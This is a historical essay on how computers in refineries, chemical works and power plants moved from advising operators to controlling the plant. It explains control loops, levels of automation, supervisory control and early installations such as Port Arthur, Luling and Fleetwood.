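# Human supervision of computer-controlled industrial plants: how computers went from advising operators to making the decisions

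## What plant computers decide and what their supervisors do

In a computer-controlled refinery, chemical works, power station or power grid, computers run the operation from minute to minute, while a few people set its goals, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. This arrangement developed in stages. The first plant computers, in the 1950s, recorded readings and printed advice, and the operators on shift decided whether to follow it. Later computers changed the plant's settings themselves, and some also took over control of the valves. Engineers, managers and operators often waited years before taking these steps, and people still make some of the decisions.

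MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Nuclear and Process Control Plants* describe nuclear power stations, refineries, steelworks, paper mills and milk pasteurisation plants as large, complex, risky and highly automated. Operators do much of their work at a distance, through instruments and a console. The smallest piece of automatic equipment in such a plant is older than the computer, and everything the computers later did builds on it.

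### The control loop

A control loop is a sensor, a controller and a valve or motor that together hold one quantity, such as temperature, pressure or flow, at a chosen value called the set point.

Suppose steam heats a chemical reactor. The sensor reads 172 °C and the set point is 180 °C. The controller subtracts the reading from the set point to get an error of 8 °C, and opens the steam valve by half a percentage point for each degree of error. The valve opens by 4 points, say from 40 per cent open to 44. The reactor warms, the error shrinks, and the controller adjusts the valve again.

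Most real controllers use a somewhat richer rule, which Smith, in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, a survey from 1970, writes in this form:

m = K × (e + (1/T₁) ∫ e dt + T₂ de/dt) + m₀

Here m is the valve position, e the error, K the gain (0.5 in the reactor) and m₀ the valve position when the loop went into automatic; T₁ and T₂ are times that an engineer sets when tuning the controller. The first term is the proportional response from the example, and on its own it usually leaves some error. If the reactor needs the valve at 43 per cent to keep its temperature steady, the temperature settles at 174 °C, because it takes an error of 6 °C to open the valve the extra 3 points. The integral term removes this error by adding steam for as long as any error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. According to Smith, well over three-quarters of applications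 omitted it, mainly because engineers found a controller with all three terms hard to tune.

The loop compensates for disturbances, which are changes that the plant cannot adjust for itself, such as a colder day or a different batch of raw material. It does not determine whether 180 °C is the right temperature. A plant in Smith's day had from a few controllers to a hundred or more, and each had to be given a set point.

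### Three layers

Operators and engineers chose the set points for a long time, but a computer program in a layer above the control loops can also choose them. According to Smith, the program needs the costs of raw materials and utilities, the value, composition and specifications of the products, the present readings, and the limits within which the plant must stay. A mathematical model of the process uses these to predict the profit from each way of running the plant. A hotter reactor may make more product per hour but also use more steam, so the best temperature changes with prices and the feed. On a given afternoon, the program may find that 183 °C would earn more than 180 °C.

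Choosing an operating strategy is a different kind of decision from moving a valve and, in Smith's account, a harder one for people to get right. The best strategy is often not obvious to the staff because a change in one part of the plant affects others. Programs for choosing a strategy earned the most where throughput was high, where the plant was too complex for people to choose correctly every time, or where materials and markets changed often. The main obstacle was building the model, which typically took several engineers a year or more and could easily account for a quarter of the project's cost.

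The protection system is equipment separate from both layers that shuts the plant down or starts emergency cooling when a reading passes a limit. In the reactor, it might cut off the steam and open the cooling water at 195 °C, overriding the controller and the program. The program has its own safety limits, but they only restrict which set points it may choose. A stuck sensor or a bad model could still let the reactor exceed those limits, so the protection system should not depend on the same program.

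Smith also described layers of computers above the single plant. One computer would coordinate a complex of plants, since the best course for one plant may not be the best for the whole complex. Another, at company headquarters, would use market information to make "some policy decisions". He expected decisions from the top to reach the plants in hours instead of the usual weeks or months.

### One reactor in three modes

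The reactor is still at 172 °C with a set point of 180 °C, and the program has just calculated that 183 °C would be more profitable. The next step depends on how the company has connected the computer.

In operating-guide mode, also called advisory or open-loop mode, the computer only displays its result. The operator reads "183 °C" and decides whether to use it. She may know that a cooler downstream is fouled and cannot take the extra heat, in which case she leaves the set point unchanged, and the controller still opens the valve by 4 points for an error of 8 °C. If she agrees with the computer, she turns the set-point dial to 183 °C. The error becomes 11 °C, and the controller opens the valve by 5.5 points.

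In closed-loop mode the result goes straight to the plant without an operator's approval. One way to build this is set-point control by computer, in which the computer changes the existing controller's set point to 183 °C and the controller works out the 5.5 points as before. The other is direct digital control, in which the computer replaces the separate controller. It reads 172 °C, subtracts it from 183 °C, multiplies by 0.5 and sends the valve its new position. In either arrangement the operator can still override (cancel or replace) the automatic decision, but the temperature will rise if she does nothing.

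| Mode | Choice of 183 °C | Calculation of the 5.5 points | If the computer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating guide | Operator, on the computer's advice | Separate controller | The advice stops; the loop carries on |
| Set-point control by computer | Computer | Separate controller | The controller keeps holding 183 °C |
| Direct digital control | Operator or a computer program | Computer | The valve stays where it was |

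As the table shows, direct digital control means that a computer calculates the valve position, but the name does not indicate who chooses the set point. An operator can type 183 °C into a direct digital system and keep the economic decision, while in a plant with old-fashioned controllers a computer can make that decision entirely.

The last column shows the fallback, which is what the plant does when the computer stops. Under computer set-point control, the set points stay at their last values and the controllers keep regulating. Designers of direct digital systems normally arranged for every output to freeze at its last valid value, so the steam valve would stay at 45.5 per cent. If the feed then turned colder, the reactor would cool, and no automatic device would respond until a person or a backup took over. Smith reports that a workshop of users put the availability they needed at 99.95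 per cent, or about four hours of failure a year. Many companies installed a complete set of conventional controllers as backup, and so lost the hardware savings that had first made direct digital control attractive. By 1970 the case for it rested on capabilities that separate controllers lacked, such as correcting for a measured disturbance before it affected the temperature.

Handing a valve back and forth between operator and computer also takes some care. A direct digital system recalculates at intervals; one rule of thumb was every second for flows, every five seconds for pressures and every twenty for temperatures. If the computer calculates the full valve position each time, it needs the position where the operator left the valve, or the valve will jump at handover. Programmers could avoid the jump, and achieve what engineers call "bumpless transfer", by having the computer calculate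 only the change in position. With the proportional rule alone, the change is K times the difference between the new error and the previous one. If K is 0.5 and the set point goes from 180 °C to 183 °C, the error goes from 8 °C to 11 °C and the valve moves by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points from wherever it stands.

### Levels of automation

A company can choose from more than these three arrangements. A computer might offer several temperatures, wait for the operator to press a button, or announce a change and make it ten minutes later. The best-known attempt to put such cases in order is a ten-level scale from outside the process industries. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed approaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere to the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The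 right-hand column applies the scale to the reactor.

| Level | Division of work | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, then hands it to the machine to carry out | The operator picks 183 °C and enters it |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The screen lists 180, 183 and 186 °C with expected profits |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | The list marks 183 °C as best |
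| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out | The screen shows only 183 °C; the operator enters it or ignores it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the computer changes the set point |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The change follows in ten minutes unless the operator cancels it |
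| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards | The set point changes and a message appears |
| 8 | The computer tells the person only on request | The operator learns of the change by looking it up |
| 9 | The computer tells the person only if it determines that the person should know | The program reports only changes it rates as important |
| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all | The program settles even whether to review the temperature |

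The computer goes from advising to deciding between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 it can change the set point only if a person approves, while at level 6 it makes the change unless a person objects. If the computer proposes raising a reactor from 180 °C to 183 °C and the operator is too busy with a leaking pump to respond, the reactor stays at 180 °C under level 5 and goes to 183 °C under level 6. Levels 2 to 4 are versions of operating-guide mode, and closed-loop mode starts at level 6. From level 7 upwards the operator has no part in the choice, and the levels differ mostly in how much the computer tells her. *Levels of automation*, in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' PetroWiki, gives oil and gas engineers a revised version with eight levels, which keeps the break between advising and deciding in the same place but drops the fine distinctions about who is told what.

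*Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, explains that the scale responded to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. Sheridan replies in the book that the original paper was not meant to provide any.

A level number describes a single decision, and a plant involves thousands of them, so calling the whole plant "level 4" would be nearly meaningless. The reactor's control loop moves the steam valve all day without anyone's approval, while in the same control room the choice of temperature may be at level 4.

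A single scale of automation also combines different parts of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In one version of the reactor, a computer collects and checks hundreds of readings and forecasts the yield, but the operator chooses the temperature and enters it. In another, the operator studies the laboratory results herself and chooses 183 °C, and a direct digital system carries out the change. She makes the decision in both versions, but her daily work would be quite different. Which functions are automated also affects performance. In an experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), automating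 the acting helped people most while everything worked, but people who no longer did the acting themselves recovered worse when the automation failed.

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects that the scale treats any increase in automation as a loss of human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should seek a high degree of both. The steam loop supports his view, since an operator with a reliable loop, a clear display and a working override controls the temperature better than one who turns the valve herself. His axes are less useful when the program and the operator disagree over whether to choose 180 °C or 183 °C, because one of them has to prevail and the old scale at least shows which.

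Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control and found models of this kind of little use for predicting how well people and automation would perform together. The levels are more useful as a vocabulary for stating who decides what.

### The supervisor's work

Once the computer makes the minute-by-minute decisions, the operator's job is to supervise it. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divides this work into planning, teaching the computer (by which he means giving it commands), monitoring, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience.

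For the reactor, planning means deciding what to make this week and how hot the reactor may get, perhaps 185 °C at most. The operator instructs the computer by entering that limit and the current prices, then monitors the reactor. If the temperature sensor sticks at 172 °C while the reactor is heating up, the error the controller calculates never shrinks, and a controller with an integral term keeps adding steam. The displayed temperature looks steady, so she has to catch the fault from something else, such as rising pressure, and intervene by switching the valve to manual. Learning from the fault could mean asking for a second sensor afterwards.

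Supervisors spend most of their time monitoring, and *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* explains why. The supervisor works "through the medium of a talented assistant" and must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether the assistant needs help. Researchers have since tested how well people's attention and skill hold up in such a job.

Sheridan distinguishes supervising a controlling computer from using a decision aid, which is a computer or a second person that answers questions and gives advice. He compares the decision aid to an organisation's research staff and the controlling computer to its production staff. In operating-guide mode, the computer is a decision aid, because it advises an operator who still does the controlling. Early decision aids were used for work without much time pressure, such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, but by 1984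 there were plans to put them in nuclear power plants, where an operator would do both, supervising one computer and taking advice from another.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop at which nine specialists discussed this kind of work for the United States National Research Council. They concluded that such a system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. That leaves the system exposed to the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor needs less manual skill and more judgement, since a controller that works correctly will still carry out a bad goal. The specialists acknowledged that little was known about the best way to divide the work between people and computers, and observed that government and industry were adopting the technology anyway.

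### Two meanings of "supervisory control"

Sheridan called all this "supervisory control", a term process engineers were already using for something else. For Smith, the supervisor is the computer, which changes the set points of the controllers that move the valves. Hughes Aircraft held the Exner patent on using a digital computer to provide the set point for an analogue controller, and computer makers were negotiating licences around 1970. Nimmo (2007), in *What is a supervisory system?*, still defines the early form as a computer that changes the set points of electronic controllers. His example is the start-up of a polymer plant, where operators who adjusted the set points themselves often overcorrected and upset the process further.

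Sheridan uses "supervisory control" to mean a person supervising a computer. Smith's sense doesn't require a person, so a program that moves the reactor's set point to 183 °C is supervisory control even if the control room is empty. In Smith's survey, direct digital control is the alternative to supervisory control, but an operator who sets the goals of a direct digital system and watches over it is exercising supervisory control in Sheridan's sense.

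## 1954 to 1965: from printed advice to computers that moved the controls

Refineries and chemical works began to install digital equipment in 1954, and at first it only recorded readings. By 1959 a computer at a Texas refinery was changing set points, and in 1962 computers in Texas and Lancashire took over control loops from the separate controllers that had moved the valves.

### Data loggers

A data logger reads a plant's instruments one after another, converts each signal to a number and prints it on a log sheet. Several companies that made data loggers already sold controllers and recorders, and had been cutting costs by connecting many instruments in turn to a single recorder. According to *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002), these companies saw digital equipment as a better way to record and display readings, not as a way to control the plant. An early Taylor Instruments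 system used electric typewriters, printers and scanners that other firms had developed for computers.

Freilich (1959), in *Process Computer Control*, calls the loggers of 1954 the first widespread use of digital techniques in the petroleum and chemical industries. They also added up flows over time, did simple calculations and checked readings against alarm limits. Freilich, an engineer at the computer maker Burroughs, shows how a small digital computer would do such a check in eight instructions. For example, if the signal from a pressure gauge is 62, the computer multiplies it by a stored constant of 8 and adds another of 20 to get a pressure of 516 pounds per square inch. It stores the result and subtracts the limit of 500. Because the answer is positive, the computer prints the pressure before going on to the next gauge; if it were zero or negative, the computer would skip the printing.

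Loggers rarely paid for themselves in a working plant. According to Freilich, they were no more part of the control loop than an ordinary chart recorder, so they didn't affect how much the plant made. Control rooms also had plenty of instruments already. Loggers could pay for themselves in pilot plants, which companies build to collect data before they build the full-sized version.

Phister (1959), in *How To Plan Computer Control*, was less dismissive of loggers. He reported that companies had justified buying loggers that cost more than a complete control computer because they provided better data and reduced manual calculation. But Phister was director of engineering at Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, which sold control computers, and he too thought that the cost of a computer had to be justified mainly by improvements to the process. Freilich credits loggers with bringing digital methods into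 the control room. Studies of whether loggers were worth their cost also drew attention to calculations that could raise yield or quality.

### Advice from a distant computer

Operators control a plant through temperatures, pressures and flows, but its owners care about other quantities, such as the yield, the heat lost and how fast the catalyst wears out. Freilich calls these secondary variables. No instrument shows them directly, so someone has to calculate them from many readings, and before the computer nobody could do that fast enough to act on the result. An operator might hold every temperature at its set point while deposits built up in a heat exchanger and the yield fell.

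Some companies already did the calculations on a general-purpose computer away from the plant. Staff copied the readings from charts and log sheets, punched them into cards or tape and sent the results back as operating guides. According to Phister, the raw material, the weather or the state of the equipment often changed several times a day and sometimes every hour or minute, so a guide could be out of date by the time it arrived. A printed table covering every combination of conditions would usually have been too cumbersome to use.

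Engineers from DuPont and Burroughs tried a faster method early in 1956. They connected a chemical process at DuPont's works in Niagara Falls, New York, by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia. The computer received about ten measurements and calculated the yield, the production rate and the material losses. As far as Freilich knew, no digital computer had worked in real time with a chemical process before. The engineers set up the link temporarily to find out whether a plant could operate this way.

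A second trial followed in August 1956 on a new boiler of the West Penn Power Company, near Pittsburgh. A logger recorded the boiler's readings during start-up, and a teletype sent them to the New York office of Babcock & Wilcox, where a Burroughs computer calculated the boiler's efficiency, gas temperatures and heat absorption. The results reached the boiler within an hour. The engineers completed 322 test runs in less than a month and found that ordinary commercial instruments were good enough to reveal changes in the secondary variables. The system was used more to test the boiler than to run it, and the computer did not change any settings in either trial.

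In September 1958 a Daystrom computer went into service at a Louisiana Power & Light Company power station in Sterling, Louisiana. Bennett counts it as the first industrial computer installation. It monitored the plant, and the operators still made every adjustment, as they had with the first loggers four years earlier.

Bennett traces the idea of controlling a process by digital computer to a 1948 article in *Scientific American*, and two Shell engineers, Long and Holzmann, published a fuller proposal in 1951. Stout and Williams (1995) write in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* that applications had to wait for small, reliable and fairly cheap machines, and for companies determined to sell them. Early computers depended on thousands of vacuum tubes. One insurance company reported that its UNIVAC was available 81 per cent of the time. Bennett says this was very high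 for the early 1950s, but at that rate a plant would be without its computer for the equivalent of 69 days a year. Commercial computers with transistors appeared towards the end of the decade, and by July 1959 Freilich could compare nine digital computers on the market for process work.

### Guides first, control later

A computer on site could read the instruments itself and print new advice every few minutes. Freilich considered this operating-guide mode a likely first step because a breakdown would only stop the advice, and the operator could handle unusual situations that no program covered.

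Closed-loop mode also required data on how much each set point affected yield and quality, which many companies did not have. Many processes also responded so slowly that a computer could easily overcorrect. Freilich reports that some systems then being installed as operating guides could already adjust the set points automatically. Their owners intended to let them do so once they had enough operating data and confidence. Months of use as guides would provide both, because the computer collected readings for the mathematical model while the staff compared its advice with their own judgement.

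Phister describes how his company moved from advice to control. For the first few weeks, the computer only logged instrument readings, so that engineers could find wiring faults. It then ran the full control program but printed the results for the operators instead of sending them to the plant. The operators examined this advice and made the adjustments. Meanwhile, engineers fed the computer false readings to simulate emergencies and checked that it responded as planned.

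This trial period lasted days or weeks in Phister's plan, though many managers, engineers and operators had reasons to keep the computer as an adviser for much longer. When they were satisfied, the installers connected the computer's outputs to the controllers one at a time. In the reactor with the 180 °C set point, the computer might first take over the temperature setting while the operator kept setting the feed rate. If there was then a problem with the temperature, she would know which connection to suspect.

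The plan included a fallback for when the computer stopped. Separate devices would switch it off in specified abnormal conditions and hold the set points, and the operator would choose any new ones. Phister expected this to happen only about once every couple of months, which would give operators little practice, so he wanted the company to drill them regularly in running the plant without the computer. He also wanted operators to help write the procedures.

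Before a plant used a computer, Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge had two to six engineers study the plant for four to eight months, free of charge to the customer. The engineers built a model of the process and its profit, then used a week to a month of past readings to calculate how the computer would have run the plant during that time. They estimated the computer's value from the difference between the calculated and actual results, though the calculated results were only as accurate as the model.

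Phister put the cost of a system at $200,000 to $300,000, including instruments and engineering. His rule of thumb was that a system should pay for itself within two years, which meant that the value the process added to its raw materials, multiplied by the largest expected percentage improvement, had to be at least half the cost. He admitted that the improvement could be hard to measure afterwards, because it was small and nobody could know how the plant would have performed without the computer.

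Unlike computers that relied on equations, Westinghouse's Opcon worked by experiment. It changed one or more settings, measured the effect on the secondary variables and repeated this until it found no further improvement. In the reactor, it might raise the temperature from 180 °C to 181 °C, check whether profit rose, and then try 182 °C. This meant engineers didn't have to build a model. But many processes take hours to show the full effect of a change, and the feed or the weather may also change in that time, so the computer could attribute the effect to the wrong cause. The search also became extremely slow when there were many settings to try. Westinghouse had used Opcon in its own manufacturing and on a process at Dow Chemical.

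Freilich reports that Sun Oil doubted whether most processes needed a complex, permanently connected computer. The company planned to try several computers on a full-sized distillation tower handling about 200 barrels an hour, find the best method of control, and build the simplest device that could carry it out. It would then move the expensive computer to the next process.

### Port Arthur, 1959

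According to Bennett, Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, was the first industrial plant with a control system based on a digital computer. The computer was an RW-300 from Ramo-Wooldridge, a military engineering firm that had worked on the United States Air Force's ballistic missiles since 1953. The firm became part of Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge in 1958. Texaco and Ramo-Wooldridge began the project in 1956, and their engineers spent more than two and a half years on a 318-page feasibility study, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *History of the HPI* (2022). The system cost about $300,000 and was initially meant to make the refinery unit it controlled 6 to 10 per cent more efficient. By Phister's rule of thumb, a 10 per cent improvement would have justified that price if the unit added at least $1.5 million a year to the value of its feed.

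The computer took in 103 measurements, including analyses of the gas entering and leaving the unit. It calculated how active the catalyst still was and which settings would give the most product for the least cost, then sent its results to 14 outputs. Nine of these changed the set points of conventional controllers, and the other five went directly to the valves that fed the reactors.

Port Arthur therefore combined computer set-point control with a small amount of direct digital control. Hydrocarbon Processing calls the RW-300 the first direct digital control computer at a refinery, but only about a third of its outputs were used for direct digital control. The magazine also calls Port Arthur the first fully automatic, computer-controlled industrial process. That claim is safer if limited to digital computers, because Freilich, writing a few months after the system started, lists an analogue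 computer at Humble Oil among those already optimising a process automatically.

Accounts differ on the date and on what the unit did. Bennett gives March 1959. McMahon, in *Remembering Simon Ramo, PhD, forefather of modern industrial process control*, gives 15 March, and Hydrocarbon Processing gives 4 April. According to an editor's note on Knowledge (XXG), a wiki copy and a weak source, the loop closed on 12 March; the note cites *Business Week* of 4 April 1959. If that citation is right, 4 April is probably the magazine's publication date, not the date of the event. Mid-March is most likely, but the exact day is uncertain.

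The unit very likely carried out polymerisation, which joins light gas molecules into heavier ones for petrol. Bennett and Hydrocarbon Processing both describe it this way, and Hydrocarbon Processing puts its capacity at 1,600 barrels a day. Laspe's 1963 paper, *On Stream Computers*, also lists it as catalytic polymerisation. McMahon calls it a catalytic isomerisation unit, which would rearrange molecules without joining them, but Laspe worked for the company that supplied the computer and was writing only four years after the event.

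The results are less well documented than the plans. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* says the system improved efficiency and reduced spending on replacement catalyst, but gives no figures.

### Luling: sixty changes a shift

Monsanto's ammonia plant at Luling, Louisiana, shows more clearly what a computer could do that operators could not. Ammonia is a compound of hydrogen and nitrogen. In the plant's first vessel, natural gas reacted with steam to make hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Air entering the second vessel supplied the nitrogen, and in the third the carbon monoxide reacted with more steam to make more hydrogen. Compressors then raised the pressure of the gas from about 20 to 5,500 pounds per square inch, with purification along the way, and the final reactors turned it into ammonia. The gas needed about three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen. That ratio was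 fixed once the gas left the third vessel, so the flows of natural gas, steam and air had to be right at the start.

The compressors limited production. They accounted for a large part of the cost of an ammonia plant, and companies tended to buy little spare capacity. Internal combustion engines drove the compressors, and their available power varied with the outside air temperature and the mechanical condition of the machines. The most gas the plant could handle therefore differed between noon and midnight. An operator who left the flow unchanged would waste capacity as the air cooled or overload the compressors as it warmed.

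The computer, another RW-300, first calculated how much gas the compressors could take at that moment. It then solved equations for the chemical reactions to find the flows that would use all of this capacity and still give the right mixture, and it passed them as set points to the flow controllers. Laspe reproduces the eleven objectives by which Monsanto justified the system. The first four are in order of priority:

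1. Keep the gas flow at its maximum as the weather and the process change.
2. Keep the best ratio of hydrogen to nitrogen.
3. Keep the best level of leftover methane, unless this conflicts with the first two.
4. Make the conversion of carbon monoxide as efficient as possible, unless this conflicts with the first three.

The engineers settled such conflicts in advance by ranking the objectives. If more methane in the gas allowed a higher flow, the computer would accept the extra methane. The remaining objectives included holding the mixture steady at reduced flow, controlling the fuel and air to the furnace, keeping a specified proportion of steam in the gas and logging the important readings.

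Three objectives dealt with failures and abnormal behavior. The computer was to cut the flow of raw materials immediately and safely if a compressor failed. It was to send the operator a message when the process or an instrument behaved abnormally. It was also to detect faults in the instruments and in itself, sound an alarm and keep the faults from affecting the process. The first objective went further than the fallback in Phister's plan, which kept the settings unchanged. Keeping the old flow would be wrong after a compressor failure, so the computer had to change the settings without waiting for the operator.

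Laspe quotes Eisenhardt and Williams's description of the results from the November 1960 issue of *Control Engineering*. Without the computer, the operator made small changes to hold the temperatures and gas mixture steady, and larger changes in throughput "only several times a shift" at best. The computer changed the throughput every eight minutes, or 60 times in an eight-hour shift. The log sheets also showed steadier temperatures and gas compositions than "even the best operator" achieved.

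Operating-guide mode would have suited this job poorly. To follow printed advice at the same rate, an operator would have had to reset a group of flow controllers every eight minutes, all shift, on top of other work. An operator who acted on one message in ten would have been back to about six changes a shift.

The evidence that the system was profitable is weaker. Laspe worked for the vendor, and the passage he quotes comes from the plant's engineers, so both had an interest in reporting success. He says the expected gains were real but gives no figures because the companies considered them proprietary. The comparison of log sheets was also informal. Still, the explanation for the gain is plausible, because frequent adjustment should help most in a plant whose capacity changes all day.

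### Direct digital control

At Luling and in most of the loops at Port Arthur, separate controllers still moved the valves. In 1962, two chemical companies each replaced such controllers with a computer. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) began work in 1959 with Ferranti, a British electronics company, on a system for its soda ash works at Fleetwood, Lancashire. The project became public in 1961, which, according to Bennett, prompted Monsanto's engineers to try the idea quickly with Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge. Their trial, at an ethylene unit in Texas City, Texas, started in March 1962, eight months before Fleetwood's system. The Computer History Museum places the Monsanto plant in Louisiana, apparently confusing it with Luling.

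The Texas City trial lasted three months and covered ten loops on one distillation column, including flows, pressures and temperatures. Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, report that no computer built for direct digital control was available, so the engineers programmed an RW-300 to imitate one. It read each variable once a second. All ten loops responded at least as well as they had with conventional controllers, and most responded faster and more smoothly. The engineers attributed the improvement to more exact tuning, because they could change each setting in the computer independently, whereas the dials on a conventional controller affected one another. From this ten-loop trial, they estimated that a 200-loop system would cost $500 to $1,000 less per loop than conventional equipment.

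Fleetwood was a bigger commitment. The Ferranti computer could handle 256 measurements and 120 control loops, and from November 1962 the works used 224 of the measurements and 98 of the loops. Engineers programmed it by pushing small magnetic pegs into trays of holes. A peg stood for 1 and an empty hole for 0, and each tray had 64 rows of 24 bits, according to Our Computer Heritage, a site on the history of British computers. In a 1961 brochure, Ferranti had presented supervision by computer, or even direct control of the plant, as the next stage after data logging and alarms.

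The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the Fleetwood machine, *Argus 200 process control computer*, describes it as "said to be" the world's first direct digital control system for an industrial process. Texas City had used direct digital control earlier, but only in a short trial on one column, and Port Arthur had five direct digital control outputs in 1959. Fleetwood has a stronger claim to be the first plant planned around direct digital control. Sources disagree on how long the system ran. Bennett gives three years, while the museum lists the computer as in place from 1962 to 1969. A recollection from Ferranti on Our Computer Heritage describes the system as experimental and says it ran for a few years, until the plant closed. The machine may have stayed at the works after it stopped controlling the process, but none of the three sources confirms this.

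Kloch and Schoeffler, at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, explain how a computer of this kind would work. For each loop it holds in memory the set point, the upper and lower limits, the previous error and two constants. A scanner connects the instruments one at a time, and the computer does the following with each reading:

1. It converts the signal to a number and checks it against the limits.
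2. If the reading is outside the limits, it sounds an alarm and returns control to the operator.
3. If the reading is within the limits, it subtracts it from the set point to find the new error.
4. It calculates how far to move the valve, sends the movement to the valve's motor and stores the new error for next time.

The calculation in the fourth step keeps the proportional and integral terms of the controller rule and drops the derivative term, which made the computer too sensitive to electrical noise. It can be written as:

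Δm = A × eₙ − B × eₙ₋₁

Here Δm is the change in the valve position, eₙ the new error and eₙ₋₁ the previous one. The constants come from adding the change in the proportional term, K × (eₙ − eₙ₋₁), to the integral term's gain over one interval of length t, K × (t/T₁) × eₙ. Collecting the terms gives A = K × (1 + t/T₁) and B = K.

Suppose the steam-heated reactor has a gain of 0.5, an integral time of 200 seconds and a reading every 10 seconds. A is then 0.525 and B is 0.5. If the temperature has just risen from 172 °C to 173 °C with the set point still at 180 °C, the error has fallen from 8 °C to 7 °C. The computer calculates 0.525 × 7 − 0.5 × 8 = −0.325 and closes the valve by about a third of a percentage point. The reactor is still too cold, but it is warming, so it needs slightly less steam.

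In their design, a stepping motor turns the valve a small fixed amount for each electrical pulse. If each pulse moves the valve a tenth of a point, the computer closes it by three tenths by storing the number 3 and the closing direction, then sending pulses and subtracting 1 after each until the number reaches zero. The motor then stays in place until more pulses arrive, even if the computer has stopped.

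A computer that reads an instrument at intervals works with old information in between. Freilich showed in 1959 that a loop becomes less stable as the readings get further apart, because the controller keeps acting on an error that has already changed. He thought computers fast enough to avoid this in every loop were too expensive for most plants, unless engineers found more sophisticated control calculations. In 1964, Kloch and Schoeffler reported general agreement on intervals like those in Smith's survey, except that they gave 10 seconds for temperatures instead of 20. A plant with about 200 loops would need about 150 readings a second, which existing equipment could easily handle.

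The operator could still enter new set points, change the constants, ask for readings and override the computer when conditions called for it. When a loop's reading went out of limits, the computer gave control of that loop back to her. She then had to work out whether the process or the instrument was at fault, after a period of not controlling the loop.

Reliability was a greater worry than with set-point control. If a conventional controller failed, it affected one loop, but if the computer failed, it could stop the whole process and spoil a lot of product. Monsanto, Corning Glass, DuPont and other users wanted 99.95 per cent availability, and Kloch and Schoeffler judged that the computers on sale would have to become about ten times more reliable to reach it. Some companies kept conventional controllers as backup, often only for the critical loops, and the handover could be automatic.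 Bennett describes electronic controllers that took over if the computer failed to update a valve's position within a set time. Instrument makers strongly promoted this kind of backup, which also protected their sales.

### Counting the installations

Trade journals published several counts in the early 1960s, but they counted different things. Laspe collected three of them:

| Count | What it covers | Total | Chemical and petroleum plants |
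|---|---|---|---|
| March, probably 1961 | Closed-loop installations, running or due to run by early 1962 | 35 | Nearly half |
| September 1961 | Process control computers in use | 63 | 20 |
| May 1962 | Control computers sold | 159 | 43 |

These counts cover different things, so they do not show that closed-loop systems grew from 35 to 159 in about a year. Only the first count is limited to closed-loop systems, and it includes some that had not started. The last count includes computers that customers had bought but might not yet have installed, and it does not separate those that controlled a plant from those that only advised or recorded.

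Laspe's list of computers in chemical and petroleum plants has 34 entries, including machines still on order. Nine are loggers, including computers on the catalytic cracking units of two large oil companies, and a tenth did product calculations. The other 24 may have controlled a process. Texaco's and Monsanto's certainly did, but the list does not show how many of the others were still only advising operators, so at most 24 of the computers ran closed loops.

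In 1961, *Westinghouse Engineer*, the journal of a company that made control computers, described digital computer control as "still in an embryonic stage" but developing very fast. In 1963, *Industrial Process Control* still called connecting computers to controls a costly experiment for most companies, since few could engineer the whole system themselves.

According to Bennett, more than 1,000 digital computers were in use in industrial control by 1965, but he could not estimate how many of them used direct digital control. In 1964 Williams, then at Monsanto, judged that direct digital control was feasible and desirable but still lacked suitable hardware. Bennett infers from the papers that began to appear in the late 1960s that use of the technique must have been growing.

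## 1959 to 1988: why managers, engineers and operators held back

By 1960 computers were changing set points at Port Arthur and Luling, yet many companies that bought a computer left the decisions with the operator. Managers asked whether the machine would pay for itself and who would answer for its mistakes. Engineers doubted the hardware and their own models of the process. Operators stood to lose skill, status and sometimes their jobs. Better hardware and lower prices eventually removed two of these worries. People continued to worry about the models, about decisions that nobody could check in time, and about the effect on operators. Later events partly confirmed these doubts.

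### The case for an operator in between

Freilich gave the engineers' argument for operating-guide mode in 1959. If the computer fails, the plant loses only the computer's advice and is no worse off than before the company bought the computer. While the computer is working, operators can still use their own judgement, with its figures to help them.

Engineers had good reason to expect failures. According to Bennett, process companies already distrusted electronics in the early 1950s, because they doubted that vacuum tubes were reliable and because electrical equipment was a fire hazard in petrochemical works. Most of their controllers ran on compressed air. Electronic controllers were smaller and responded faster, but the established makers answered by making their compressed-air models smaller and using fewer moving parts.

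One early computer was as reliable as plants wanted. IBM's FSQ-7, built for US air defence, was out of action for about four hours a year on average, which is the 99.95 per cent availability that chemical companies later asked for. IBM achieved this by selecting components carefully and installing the machines in pairs. But an FSQ-7 cost $30 million, which was a hundred times the price of the whole system at Port Arthur and more than a refinery could pay.

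Freilich also answered the argument by pointing out that a computer failure need not shut the plant down in closed-loop mode either, if the controllers keep their last set points. He considered that mode feasible with the hardware of 1959 if an operator was there to take over. His answer is much weaker for direct digital control, where the valves themselves stop moving when the computer fails.

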